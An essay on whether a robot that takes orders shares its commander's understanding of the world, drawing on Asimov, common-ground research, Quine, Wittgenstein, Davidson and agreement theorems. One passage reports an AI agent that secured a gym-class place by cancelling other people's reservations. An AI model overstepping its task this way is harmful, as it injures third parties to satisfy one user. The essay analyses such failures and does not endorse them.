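# Does a Robot Share Its Commander's Understanding of the World?

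## What a person giving an order takes for granted

People give orders to robots in much the same words they use with each other, and they usually assume that the robot, meaning any machine that carries out instructions in the physical world, understands the situation as they do. Isaac Asimov's short story "Risk" (1955), which Roger Clarke retells in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), describes a case where it does not. A robot at the controls in a hyperspace experiment has orders to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". It pulls with a robot's strength, which bends the bar and wrecks the control mechanism.

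Nobody in the story disobeys. Whoever chose the word "firmly" was thinking of a human arm, which the robot did not have. Clarke, a consultant on information systems, calls it naive to think that a string of words has one literal meaning that a machine could look up. What an order means depends on both the speaker's context and the hearer's. The commander (anyone who gives an order, in an army or in a kitchen) rarely notices that there are two contexts.

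### Five beliefs about the robot

The assumption, then, is the commander's unstated belief that the robot understands the situation as the commander does. It breaks down into five beliefs:

1. The robot perceives the same facts.
2. It has the same concepts, which is to say that it sorts things into the same kinds, such as "cup", "clutter" or "harm".
3. It has the same background knowledge, including everything that goes without saying.
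4. It grasps what the order is for.
5. Each side knows that the other has all of this.

Take a household order: "Clear the table before the guests arrive." The commander says it from the dining-room doorway and goes upstairs to change.

A commander standing in the doorway can see a wine glass behind the fruit bowl. The robot's camera is lower, so the bowl hides the glass. When the robot lifts the bowl, its arm knocks the glass to the floor. The robot knows what a glass is and would have moved it carefully, but it lacked perceptual access, meaning it could not detect the glass from its position with its sensor.

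Suppose instead that the robot detects everything. The commander uses "clear" to mean removing the breakfast plates and newspapers but leaving the flowers, since flowers belong on a table laid for guests. The robot counts everything except furniture as clutter, so it carries the flowers out with the plates. The meaning of other verbs also depends on context. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) gives examples with "cook". If food is already in the microwave, the word can just mean switching it on. With an egg, it could mean boiling, scrambling or frying. "Cook dinner" requires knowing who will eat, what they like and where to find the ingredients.

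A pile of opened letters from the bank lies next to the newspapers. The robot rightly counts the pile as clutter and drops it into the recycling bin. The commander never thought to mention the letters because an adult guest helping out would know that people keep them. Clarke cites a grimmer version from Asimov, in which household robots tidy away important evidence from a murder scene because no one thought to order them to preserve it.

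Or the robot might deal sensibly with the glass, the flowers and the letters, but run out of shelf space and stack the remaining plates on the dining chairs. The guests are coming for dinner and need those chairs, which would have been a fine place for the plates if everyone were coming for drinks and standing all evening. The robot took the order to be about the table, but the purpose was to seat eight people around it. Armies try to close this gap by stating an operation's purpose and desired result, called the commander's intent, along with the task.

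Knowing what the other side knows is the least obvious item on the list, because a gap there can do damage even when both sides have everything else right. Suppose a guest messages both the commander and the robot that the whole party will arrive an hour early. Both now have the correct time, but neither knows that the other has it. The robot leaves the plates and goes upstairs to tell the commander, while the commander hurries down the back stairs to tell the robot. The plates are still there when the guests arrive.

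The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, makes the same point with two friends in London who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting and also assume that they both expect it. The extreme case is common knowledge, where both know a thing, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Computer scientists have proved that this ideal is unattainable when messages can get lost.

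The five overlap. "Firmly" could go under concepts, as Clarke has it when he treats it as a vague term, or under background knowledge, since a robot that knew how hard people pull would have known how hard to pull. Separating them is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a second camera would have saved the wine glass but would not have helped with the bank letters.

### Understanding an order and being willing to carry it out

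The five parts cover only whether the robot understands the order, not whether it will then do what the commander wants. The robot in "Risk" was entirely willing but did not understand. Another robot could have all five parts and still leave the plates where they are, because its designers gave it a rule that outranks the order or because its training left it with some other aim.

Asimov's plots are useful here because laws fix what his robots are willing to do. They may not injure a human being, and they must obey orders that do not conflict with this. In one plot that Clarke summarises, a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies, though neither robot would knowingly have poisoned anyone. A character in the novel complains that the law against injury forbids only what a robot *knows* to be harmful, and that its makers left out this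 qualification.

When an AI agent (software that acts through a computer) carries out an order in a way people object to, it can be hard to tell from its behavior whether it didn't know they would object or didn't care. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They attribute such cases to a missing skill, that of grasping the caveats that go unsaid because an ordinary person would already know them. That may be right, but an agent that knew people object to losing their places and gave this no weight would have done the same thing. Explaining gym etiquette would help only if the agent hadn't known it.

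A commander can also mistake obedience for understanding. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, describe a ladder of four steps in receiving a message: attending to it, perceiving its contents, understanding it and acting on it. They regard inferences down the ladder as usually safe, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it. Inferences up the ladder are risky, since sending a message does not show that anyone has read it. With robots, even the downward inference from action to understanding looks shaky. The robot in "Risk" acted promptly and with force, but that did not show it had understood the order.

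### Good enough for the purpose

People do not fully understand each other either, so even orders between people would fail a test that required complete shared understanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) offers a more usable test based on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and take each other to share. They check and repair this common ground during the exchange, a process called grounding.

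Clark and Brennan quote a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had uttered the whole question but had not managed to ask it until she showed that she had understood. Speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or a face that stays turned towards them, rather than simply waiting for complaints. They stop looking once both parties believe that the listener has understood to a criterion "sufficient for current purposes".

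How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time, presumably because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. Klein and colleagues observe that nods are enough in friendly chat, while two people working out a contract will test each other's understanding much harder. The two sides can also set different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine, and testing him long after the boy is satisfied that he understands. A commander and a robot could easily differ in the same way, with the robot ready to start before the commander is ready to let it.

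The assumption is justified for a given order if the understanding the commander can count on is good enough for what is at stake in that order. Checking that understanding also takes effort. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep down the total effort both sides put into being understood, and a clarifying question (one the receiver asks before acting, to settle what the commander meant) adds to that effort.

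Suppose one table-clearing in fifty goes wrong, and the damage usually takes ten minutes to sort out. The expected loss is twelve seconds per order, about as long as a question and its answer would take, so it hardly matters whether the robot asks. But if a week's supply of someone's heart medicine is laid out by day on the same table, leaving the assumption unchecked is reckless, even though the robot, the wording of the order and the odds of a mistake are the same.

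The commander has to guess the odds, though, and the usual ways of guessing were developed for people. Herbert Clark separates personal common ground, which comes from experiences two people have shared, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or French Canadians. Strangers infer communal common ground from small signs. Clark once noticed a book of Mozart sonatas on a new colleague's piano and mentioned that he had played some of them, which got them talking. A robot's fluent English is one of these signs, but the commander can't tell from it how much else they have in common. Clark thinks that English-speaking chatbots share only one community with their users, that of English speakers, and that nuclear physicists will wonder whether they can talk to one about quarks. That example is out of date, since current models can discuss quarks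 with anyone. His point about personal common ground has held up better. However much physics a robot has learned, it can't know which letters this family keeps unless someone in the family has told it or shown it.

### Why the assumption stays out of sight

Orders can be short and efficient because context supplies the rest. When a relay runner comes up behind a teammate and calls "stick", Klein and colleagues explain, the word stands for a longer message: I am close to you, I am reaching out the baton, put your right hand back so that I can place it in your palm. In everyday instructions too, Lindes and Skiker note, people leave out knowledge they assume to be common and often do not state their intentions clearly. The commander in the doorway did not notice leaving out the bank letters, because the thought of mentioning them never arose.

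Longer orders help only to a point. Clarke discusses the command "Do absolutely nothing until I call you!" A person who heard it would still attend to bodily functions, and would stop waiting if the call became impossible. A robot that followed the command literally would shut down most of its functions, and Clarke points out that an attacker could then disable a robot guard just by telling it to wait. A commander could not write out some orders in full even with unlimited patience. People give the order "Find out what's wrong", another of Asimov's examples, precisely when they do not know the details.

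The receiver's questions could reveal a gap in understanding, but Klein and colleagues explain why the receiver often doesn't ask. One of them, Gary, had given a talk in Scotland, and a colleague was going to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate to pass on "the presentation". She sent the slides, but he had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file. She had no reason to ask, because to her a presentation was a slide file, and the colleague had never heard of any handouts. Gary took the absence of questions as a sign that all was well, and discovered the omission only because he stopped by for a chat the day before the colleague was due to leave.

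The authors call this pattern the fundamental common ground breakdown. A receiver who does not know that something is missing cannot ask for it, and the sender takes the silence as confirmation. They doubt that a rule about reporting back would have caught it, since the associate would have spelled out what she had sent only if she had been unsure, and in that case she would have asked. Gary could have caught it by saying that he wanted the same programme in Vienna as in Scotland. A robot that files bank letters under waste paper is in the associate's position, because it too has no doubt to raise.

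The words people use for machines hide the gap further. In Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, Cindy Grimm, who teaches engineering at Oregon State University, imagines a buyer who has heard that a robot can "see" apples and pick them up. The robot has a camera and a program that searches for red pixels in a rough circle, estimates where they are and drives the gripper there. When someone walks past in a shirt with a hot-air balloon printed on it, the robot reaches toward the person to grab the balloon. Anyone who had read how the program works could have predicted this, but the buyer could not, because "see" suggests that the robot knows what people know about apples, such as that they fit in the hand and turn up in fruit bowls. Grimm would rather say that the robot "detects" an object that looks like an apple, which implies less understanding.

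Herbert Clark holds that people tacitly know that an artificial agent is not a real one, however lifelike it is. His view is compatible with Grimm's example, in which the buyer never took the robot for a person but still didn't know which parts of human vision it lacked. Recognition software has long been able to identify more than red circles, but that probably makes it harder to guess what a robot lacks. If a robot correctly names every object on the dining table, its owner still can't tell whether it knows what the chairs are for.

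## Philosophical arguments about whether different minds can share a world

Biologists and philosophers argued about whether different minds can share a world long before people commanded robots. They wrote about animals, speakers of unknown languages and pupils learning arithmetic. Much of what they said also applies to a robot's world model, which the robot uses to represent the situation, predict how it will change and decide how to act.

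### The tick and the laser scanner

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own environment, made up of everything it can perceive and do. To the animal, the rest of its surroundings might as well not exist.

Uexküll's main example is the female tick. She is blind and deaf, and the light sensitivity of her skin guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits for a mammal. An institute in Rostock had live ticks that had not fed for eighteen years. Butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, makes her let go and fall. The bump of landing on hair sets her running until she reaches warm bare skin, where she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up. He counts three features and three effects in her whole world. He thinks this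 poverty serves her well, because it makes her actions certain.

Uexküll reports that when experimenters offered ticks fluids other than blood behind an artificial membrane, the ticks drank any that were at the right temperature. In a forest, "drinks blood" and "drinks warm fluid from under a skin" describe the same behaviour, so anyone who watched ticks feeding on deer would conclude that they were after blood, and could go on believing this mistake for years.

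Some cleaning robots detect obstacles only with a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam in a circle a few inches above the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits first. To such a robot, a dining table is four thin posts, with no top and nothing on it. A shoe and a sleeping cat are both short stretches of curved surface, and a clean glass door can look like a gap. The robot can drive, turn and suck up dirt. If its owner says "keep away from the cat", the order depends on a distinction that the robot cannot make. It will usually seem to obey because it steers around everything it detects. The owner may well believe that it knows about cats until it fails to avoid the cat's tail, lying flat on the floor below the beam.

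Uexküll thought that only a living subject has an environment, and he regarded machines as tools for perceiving and acting, like spectacles and trains. In *Ontological challenges to Cohabitation with Self-taught Robots*, Borgo, an Italian researcher who studies how information systems classify things, does attribute views of the world to machines. He imagines robots that learn to cope with the world without human guidance. One has sensors for fluorides, nitrates and other compounds, and might sort things by their chemistry while ignoring their shape. Another senses its surroundings at intervals and might recognise objects but no events. Borgo suspects that humans and robots could end up with incompatible and largely incommunicable views of reality, though he calls his arguments speculative.

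It is hard to dispute that a robot cannot act on a difference its sensors don't detect. Still, "incommunicable" seems too strong. Researchers worked out the tick's world by experiment, and Uexküll described it in a book for the general public. The owner of the cleaning robot can find out where the scanner sits and get down on the floor to see what is at that height. But nothing prompts the owner to check while the robot keeps missing the cat.

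### When behaviour fits more than one meaning

Better sensors would remove much of the difference between the robot and its owner, but two parties who detect exactly the same things might still mean different things by the same word. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that no amount of observed behaviour could rule this out.

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test this, the linguist says "gavagai?" in front of rabbits and other things, and the answers all fit "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist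 could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to know which local word means "same", and changing the translation of that word can compensate for changing the translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still contradict each other.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists and cognitive scientists, use Quine's argument in *Concept Alignment* to warn against taking a chatbot's English at face value. They read Quine as showing that conversing does not by itself give anyone access to the other party's concepts. They want to judge mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure instead, and they think researchers should get machines to share human concepts before trying to give them human values.

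Quine's argument, though, applies just as well to two people who grew up on the same street, so it gives no special reason to worry about machines. And if two translations agree about all possible behaviour, the difference between them cannot cause an order to be carried out wrongly. For example, a helper who takes "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part" and goes to fetch one will still come back with a rabbit.

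A more ordinary problem for commanders is that two meanings can agree on every case so far and differ on the next. Quine's work can help them guess which words are risky. He thought that the more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker is sensing at that moment, the less its translations can diverge. "Rabbit" depends on it heavily, but "bachelor" doesn't, because nobody can pick out bachelors by looking. By the same reasoning, "glass" is a safer word in an order than "clutter".

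Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes how two people can understand the same order differently. A teacher trains a pupil to write out number series on command. At the order "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as an order to add 2 at first, 4 once he has passed 1000, 6 once he has passed 2000, and 2 more after each further thousand.

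The two rules give the same answers throughout the tested range. Testing up to 2000 would have exposed this pupil's rule, but a pupil whose rule changes at 2000 would still have passed. Any finite list of examples fits infinitely many rules that differ beyond the list.

It does not help for the teacher to insist on having meant 1002. Wittgenstein grants that the teacher meant it, but only in the sense that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked. The teacher need not have thought about that step. In another of his examples, someone says "Shew the children a game", and the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order, and he clearly expects the answer to be no. The commander who wanted the bank letters kept likewise meant something without ever thinking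 of it.

Wittgenstein states the paradox that any action can be made to fit any rule, then says that it rests on a misunderstanding, so he does not conclude that people cannot understand each other. People rarely interpret a sign-post. They follow it because they have learned to follow sign-posts. This learning works only because people react to teaching in much the same way. He imagines someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking back along the finger towards the wrist. More pointing would not correct this person. He says that an explorer can make sense of an unknown language because of the common behaviour of mankind.

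This makes his argument more worrying than Quine's for anyone who commands a robot. People mostly continue the series the same way because they share reactions that nobody had to teach them. A robot has only the reactions that its designers and its training produced. It was trained on a finite list of examples, and a good score on similar examples, like the pupil's good record up to 1000, doesn't guarantee that it will go on as its commander expects.

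### Davidson's case for a shared world

The best philosophical support for the assumption comes from Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which argues against the idea that different people or cultures might have entirely different systems of concepts. Davidson took this idea to mean that nobody could translate their languages into each other, and asked how anyone could discover this.

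Suppose an interpreter knows only which sentences a stranger accepts as true. Whether the stranger accepts a sentence depends on what the stranger believes and what the words mean, and the interpreter needs to know something about each to work out the other. The only way to start is to assume that the stranger is mostly right, as the interpreter sees things. If the stranger accepts a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the interpreter can then guess that it means "it is raining". Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson says that charity is "forced on us", because without it nobody could begin to interpret anyone.

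It follows that no interpreter could have grounds to report that strangers had radically different concepts or beliefs. An interpreter who succeeds has found wide agreement with them, and one who fails completely has no good reason to think their noises were speech.

Davidson rejects the objection that an alien system of concepts could be largely true and still untranslatable, because he thinks nobody understands what "true" means here without translation. The English sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To say in English when a foreign sentence is true, one has to put its translation after "if and only if".

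Davidson remarks that different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them. Uexküll describes animals as having separate worlds, but he plots the tick's world on a human one. He describes an animal's environment as a piece cut out of its surroundings, and says these surroundings are simply the human environment. So the tick seems to have a small part of our world rather than a different one.

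Davidson thought that if it makes no sense to say that systems of concepts differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same, so he did not claim to have shown that all speakers share one. Philosophers also disagree about whether he succeeded in his attack on the division between a system of concepts and the experience it organises. In *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, Goldberg (2012) argues that Davidson himself illustrated a way to maintain that division.

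### Why being right in most matters is not enough

Even if Davidson is right, his argument gives little assurance that an order will be understood. In his example, two friends watch a ketch sail by and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, the listener will probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged the mast's position. The listener can work this out because the two agree about boats, masts and nearly everything else. Davidson says that breakdowns in translation are intelligible when they are local enough.

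Orders fail because of local breakdowns in shared understanding. A robot could agree with its commander about most things, including tables, plates, chairs, guests and the time of day, and still put letters from the bank in the recycling because it counts them as waste paper.

Agreement on most things can also leave room for many failures. Suppose a robot and a commander understand 95 percent of words alike, each order has five words that matter, and the mismatches are scattered at random. The chance that all five words match is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, so nearly a quarter of orders would contain a word that the two understand differently. These figures are invented, and many such mismatches would do no harm, but Davidson's argument would be just as sound if the figures were accurate.

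The friends in the yawl example also have advantages that a commander often lacks. Both can see the boat, and one has heard the other say the odd word. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), which adapts Davidson's method for computers that interpret arguments, requires the interpreter to have access to the events and objects that make statements true, as the friends have access to the boat. The commander who has gone upstairs to change cannot see the table. A robot that announced "I am removing the clutter" with the flowers in its gripper would at least give a commander in the room a chance to correct it.

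Charity can even hide a mismatch. The owner who watched the cleaning robot steer around the cat and supposed that it was mostly right about cats was interpreting it much as Davidson says we must interpret each other. People have little choice about this when interpreting a stranger's speech, but they can check a robot's sensor.

### Words learned from human text

None of these writers was considering a machine that learns its words from billions of human sentences. Such a machine seems much more likely to share our concepts than a tick or one of Borgo's self-taught robots.

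The argument that a robot can share its commander's world starts from how language models learn, which is by predicting the next piece of text that a person wrote. People write about washing plates differently from how they write about putting flowers on tables or keeping letters from the bank. To predict enough of this text well, the model has to track most of the distinctions that the writers made. It therefore picks up its concepts from humans, who will also be giving it orders.

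Despite their warnings, Rane and colleagues think this is a good start. They describe PaLM-E, a 2023 robotics model whose developers began with a language model and added data from a robot's sensors. Because the model already had knowledge from text, the robot didn't have to learn everything through its own sensors and movements, and PaLM-E achieved the best results of its time on many robot-learning tasks. Rane and colleagues see a parallel with the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's theory that children first learn words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning.

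Wittgenstein lends the argument some support too. He held that the meaning of a word lies in its use, and a language model has processed more examples of use than anyone could read in a lifetime. But he meant use as part of an activity, such as fetching building stones when someone calls for them, and text records only the words. *Psychomatics* (2024) similarly distinguishes the relational meaning that language carries from the private meaning that comes from experience. This matters when a robot has to act on a word like "firmly", which caused the trouble in Asimov's story. A model can learn from text that people shake hands and close doors firmly without learning how hard to pull a particular bar.

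The main reply to the argument is that a machine can use a word fluently and still apply it to a different set of things than people do. Davidson himself gives a version of this reply. He imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and wants a man to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and thoughts. The man does so, but for all the minister knows, the new phrases now play the role of the old concepts. Davidson argues that vocabulary alone gives no basis for judging whether someone's concepts are the same as before. This applies with more force to a language model. Its training rewards it for producing the sentences that people would produce, so it would agree with people about most things whether or not it would apply words as they do in cases that nobody wrote about.

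Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Shown a wolf in snow, it gave the same answer as a person would. The classifier was far simpler than a current language model, which can describe a wolf in detail and would also answer, if asked, that letters from the bank may be worth keeping, so I expect fewer gaps of that kind now.

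A robot and its commander are more likely to differ over boundaries that people seldom write down because everyone around them takes them for granted, and over boundaries that hold in only one household.

Fluent people have such gaps too. Rane and colleagues note that young children can watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one and still believe that the tall glass holds more. Such a child uses the word "more" without trouble, and the difference in understanding shows when an adult tries to share juice fairly. Rane and colleagues nevertheless want stronger proof of understanding from machines than from people, because two people have similar bodies and much similar experience. That is a sensible reason to start with less confidence in a robot, but it isn't evidence about where any particular robot draws the boundaries of its concepts.

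Engineers can record what happens inside a robot's software in a way that nobody can with a person, which provides a kind of evidence that Quine and Davidson did not use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas the philosopher David Lewis, in a reply to Davidson, allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Chalmers wants to use records of an AI system's internal activity to work out what the system takes to be true and what it is aiming at. He describes this as a long-term project and warns that finding the right concepts inside a system is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

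Argument alone cannot settle how often mismatches occur or how much damage they do. Wittgenstein says that a sign-post sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes does not, and that this is "no longer a philosophical proposition, but an empirical one". The same is true of orders. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows that a mismatch can follow any number of successes, and Davidson argues that speakers who understand each other at all cannot be mismatched about everything. Both arguments are consistent with a robot that misunderstands one order in a million or one in four. They also apply equally to orders about flowers and orders about heart medicine, so they cannot show how much damage a mismatch would do.

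## Formal results on shared knowledge, concepts and goals

Proofs cannot show how often robots misunderstand orders either, but they do show exactly which assumptions lead to which conclusions. A commander can then ask whether those assumptions hold for a particular robot in a particular kitchen.

### Two generals and a messenger

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the coordinated attack problem to show why common knowledge cannot be attained when messages may be lost. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.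 On the night of the story, every trip succeeds.

General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it and now knows the plan. But A doesn't know that the messenger got through, and B wouldn't attack without the message, so A won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived. A wouldn't attack without it, so B won't attack yet either. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, but then doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it got through.

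To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some number is, and take the smallest. It can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must then attack without it too. So one fewer message would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. Generals who insist on a guarantee therefore never attack. As *Common knowledge revisited* points out, for a fact to become common knowledge, each party must come to know infinitely many new facts.

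Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about two muddy children to show that the higher levels of shared knowledge sometimes matter. Alice and Bob each have mud on their forehead, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known from the announcement that he was muddy, so he would have said yes the first time. Without the announcement, she couldn't have relied on Bob knowing that there was any mud. Telling each child privately would not have helped. The guest who was arriving early likewise messaged the commander and the robot separately, and a single group message would probably have saved them from running up and down different stairs.

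Most orders require much less shared knowledge than an attack at dawn. A robot that hears "clear the table" can start at once, and it does no harm if the commander is unsure for a minute whether the robot heard. Lifting a loaded table from both ends is the closest household equivalent to the attack, since the plates slide if one party lifts alone. Even then, the two only need to lift within half a second of each other. Halpern and Moses describe states of knowledge weaker than common knowledge that real systems can reach, in which the parties are sure to act eventually, or within a fixed time of one another. They also explain that parties can safely treat a fact as common knowledge, although strictly it isn't, when nothing they will ever encounter contradicts it.

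The impossibility also depends on requiring certainty. Suppose one messenger in ten fails to arrive. If A resolves to attack whatever happens and sends six messengers by separate routes, B misses the plan only if all six fail, which has a chance of one in a million. Sending more messengers never reduces that chance to zero, but few commanders need complete certainty. With a household robot, the communication link is rarely the main worry. The robot can receive "Clear the table" perfectly and still throw away flowers the commander wanted to keep.

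### How much talk it takes to agree

Even if every message arrives, two parties can hold different beliefs because they have seen different things. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to every possible state of the world before seeing any evidence, and an ideal reasoner revises them strictly by the laws of probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the theorem with the chance of rain. If Alice's estimate, *p*, and Bob's estimate, *q*, are common knowledge, the two must be equal.

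Suppose a commander and a robot are each estimating the chance that tonight's guests will eat outside. Both are certain that the guests will do so if and only if the evening is warm and the patio is dry, and both start by giving each condition an even chance. The commander then feels that it is warm, and the robot detects that the patio is dry, so each estimates 50 percent. When the commander says "50 percent", the robot can infer that it is warm, because the commander would have said zero if it were cold. The robot raises its estimate to 100 percent and says so, and the commander can then infer that the patio is dry. They agree after two messages that contained only their estimates.

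Harder questions need more rounds, but *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that the number has a modest upper limit, however much each party knows. Aaronson had suspected that the number might be absurdly large, which would explain why honest and rational people go on disagreeing. In his proof, two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They count as agreeing once their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, which takes at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreeing within 0.25 with 75 percent probability takes at most 64 messages, and agreeing within 0.1 with 90 percent probability takes at most 1,000.

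The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. Suppose an estimate of 0.5 is about to move to 0 or 1, with equal chances, when some evidence comes in. Its average stays at 0.5, but the average of its square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Informative messages always push this average up, and Aaronson shows that while the parties still disagree, each message pushes it up by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages. The parties don't even need to state exact numbers. A version in which they say only "high", "medium" or "low" also works, although the guaranteed limit in the 64-message case rises to 196,608. (Aaronson made no effort to bring that figure down.)

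These reasoners are very unlike people. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent and Alice puts it at 90. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect that hearing her number will move Bob, on average, to 90. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that. Real machines can't easily imitate these reasoners either. Aaronson's procedure takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals 262,144 in the 64-message case, and he admits that it isn't practical.

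Two parties can also agree and both be wrong. If both ignored their evidence and said 50 percent, they would agree before exchanging any messages. A commander learns little from a robot's confirmation of an estimate if both started from the same mistake.

The agreement result depends mostly on the common prior, which a commander and a robot may not have. Suppose the robot learned about dinner parties in a colder country, and its prior gives only a 30 percent chance that guests eat outside on a warm evening with a dry patio. The commander's prior still gives 100 percent. Even after they tell each other everything they have observed, they will remain at 30 and 100 percent, each knowing the other's estimate. Aaronson suggests tracing differences between two people's priors back to their causes, such as friends or kindergarten teachers, and asking what the two believed before that, but a robot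 and its commander have no such earlier point in common.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, tries to do without the common prior. For one person, one robot and a task with *D* possible states, they need at most on the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. In the proof, the two exchange messages until their knowledge divides the possible states so finely that some common prior must fit both their beliefs. Aaronson's argument then applies.

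*D* can be impractically large. If thirty objects lie on a table and each might be for clearing or for keeping, there are 2³⁰ possible states, or more than a billion, and sending that many messages at one per second would take 34 years. This is an upper limit, and a good method might need far fewer messages. The result also seems to require that the two parties together have enough information to tell the states apart, a condition the proof leaves implicit. In the patio case they don't, because neither can observe in advance what the guests will choose. No message surprises either party, so they stay at 30 and 100 however long they talk.

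Nayebi also proves a lower limit. For some sets of *M* tasks and *N* parties, any method must use a number of bits that grows with *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε). In these hard cases, each party holds a private number and they all have to estimate the total. Two parties who want to agree on one task within 0.01 with 90 percent probability need only about 5.5 bits at minimum, but ten thousand unrelated tasks would need at least 55,000. The parties in these cases share a prior, so the communication requirement comes from the number of separate things to settle. The lower limit does not require the number of bits to grow with *D*.

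Commanders usually care more about agreeing on what to do than on a number. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) adapts Aumann's kind of exchange so that each party announces which action it thinks best. The number of bits exchanged can then grow without limit, even for problems that inherently need little communication. The benefit of agreeing this way falls exponentially as the communication a problem inherently needs increases.

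### Alice's coffee

A robot can also try to learn what its commander wants through inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches what someone does and infers the goals that would make those actions sensible. The usual version assumes that the person planned with an accurate picture of the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when that picture is inaccurate.

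In their example, Alice wants coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, where she has to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked and she could walk through them, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings, and assumes that she does too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

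Rane and colleagues have the observer jointly infer Alice's goal and the simplified picture she planned with. For each combination of goal and picture, the observer multiplies how likely her route would be by how plausible the combination was beforehand, then compares the results.

Suppose the observer watches three of Alice's trips. On two of them she could reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, and she went for fast food. On the other trip the bakery was open to the street, and she went there. Say that she makes the best choice according to her own picture 95 percent of the time, and that all four combinations are equally plausible at the start. (These figures are invented, but the pattern of trips matches one of the paper's test cases.)

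| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Chance of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

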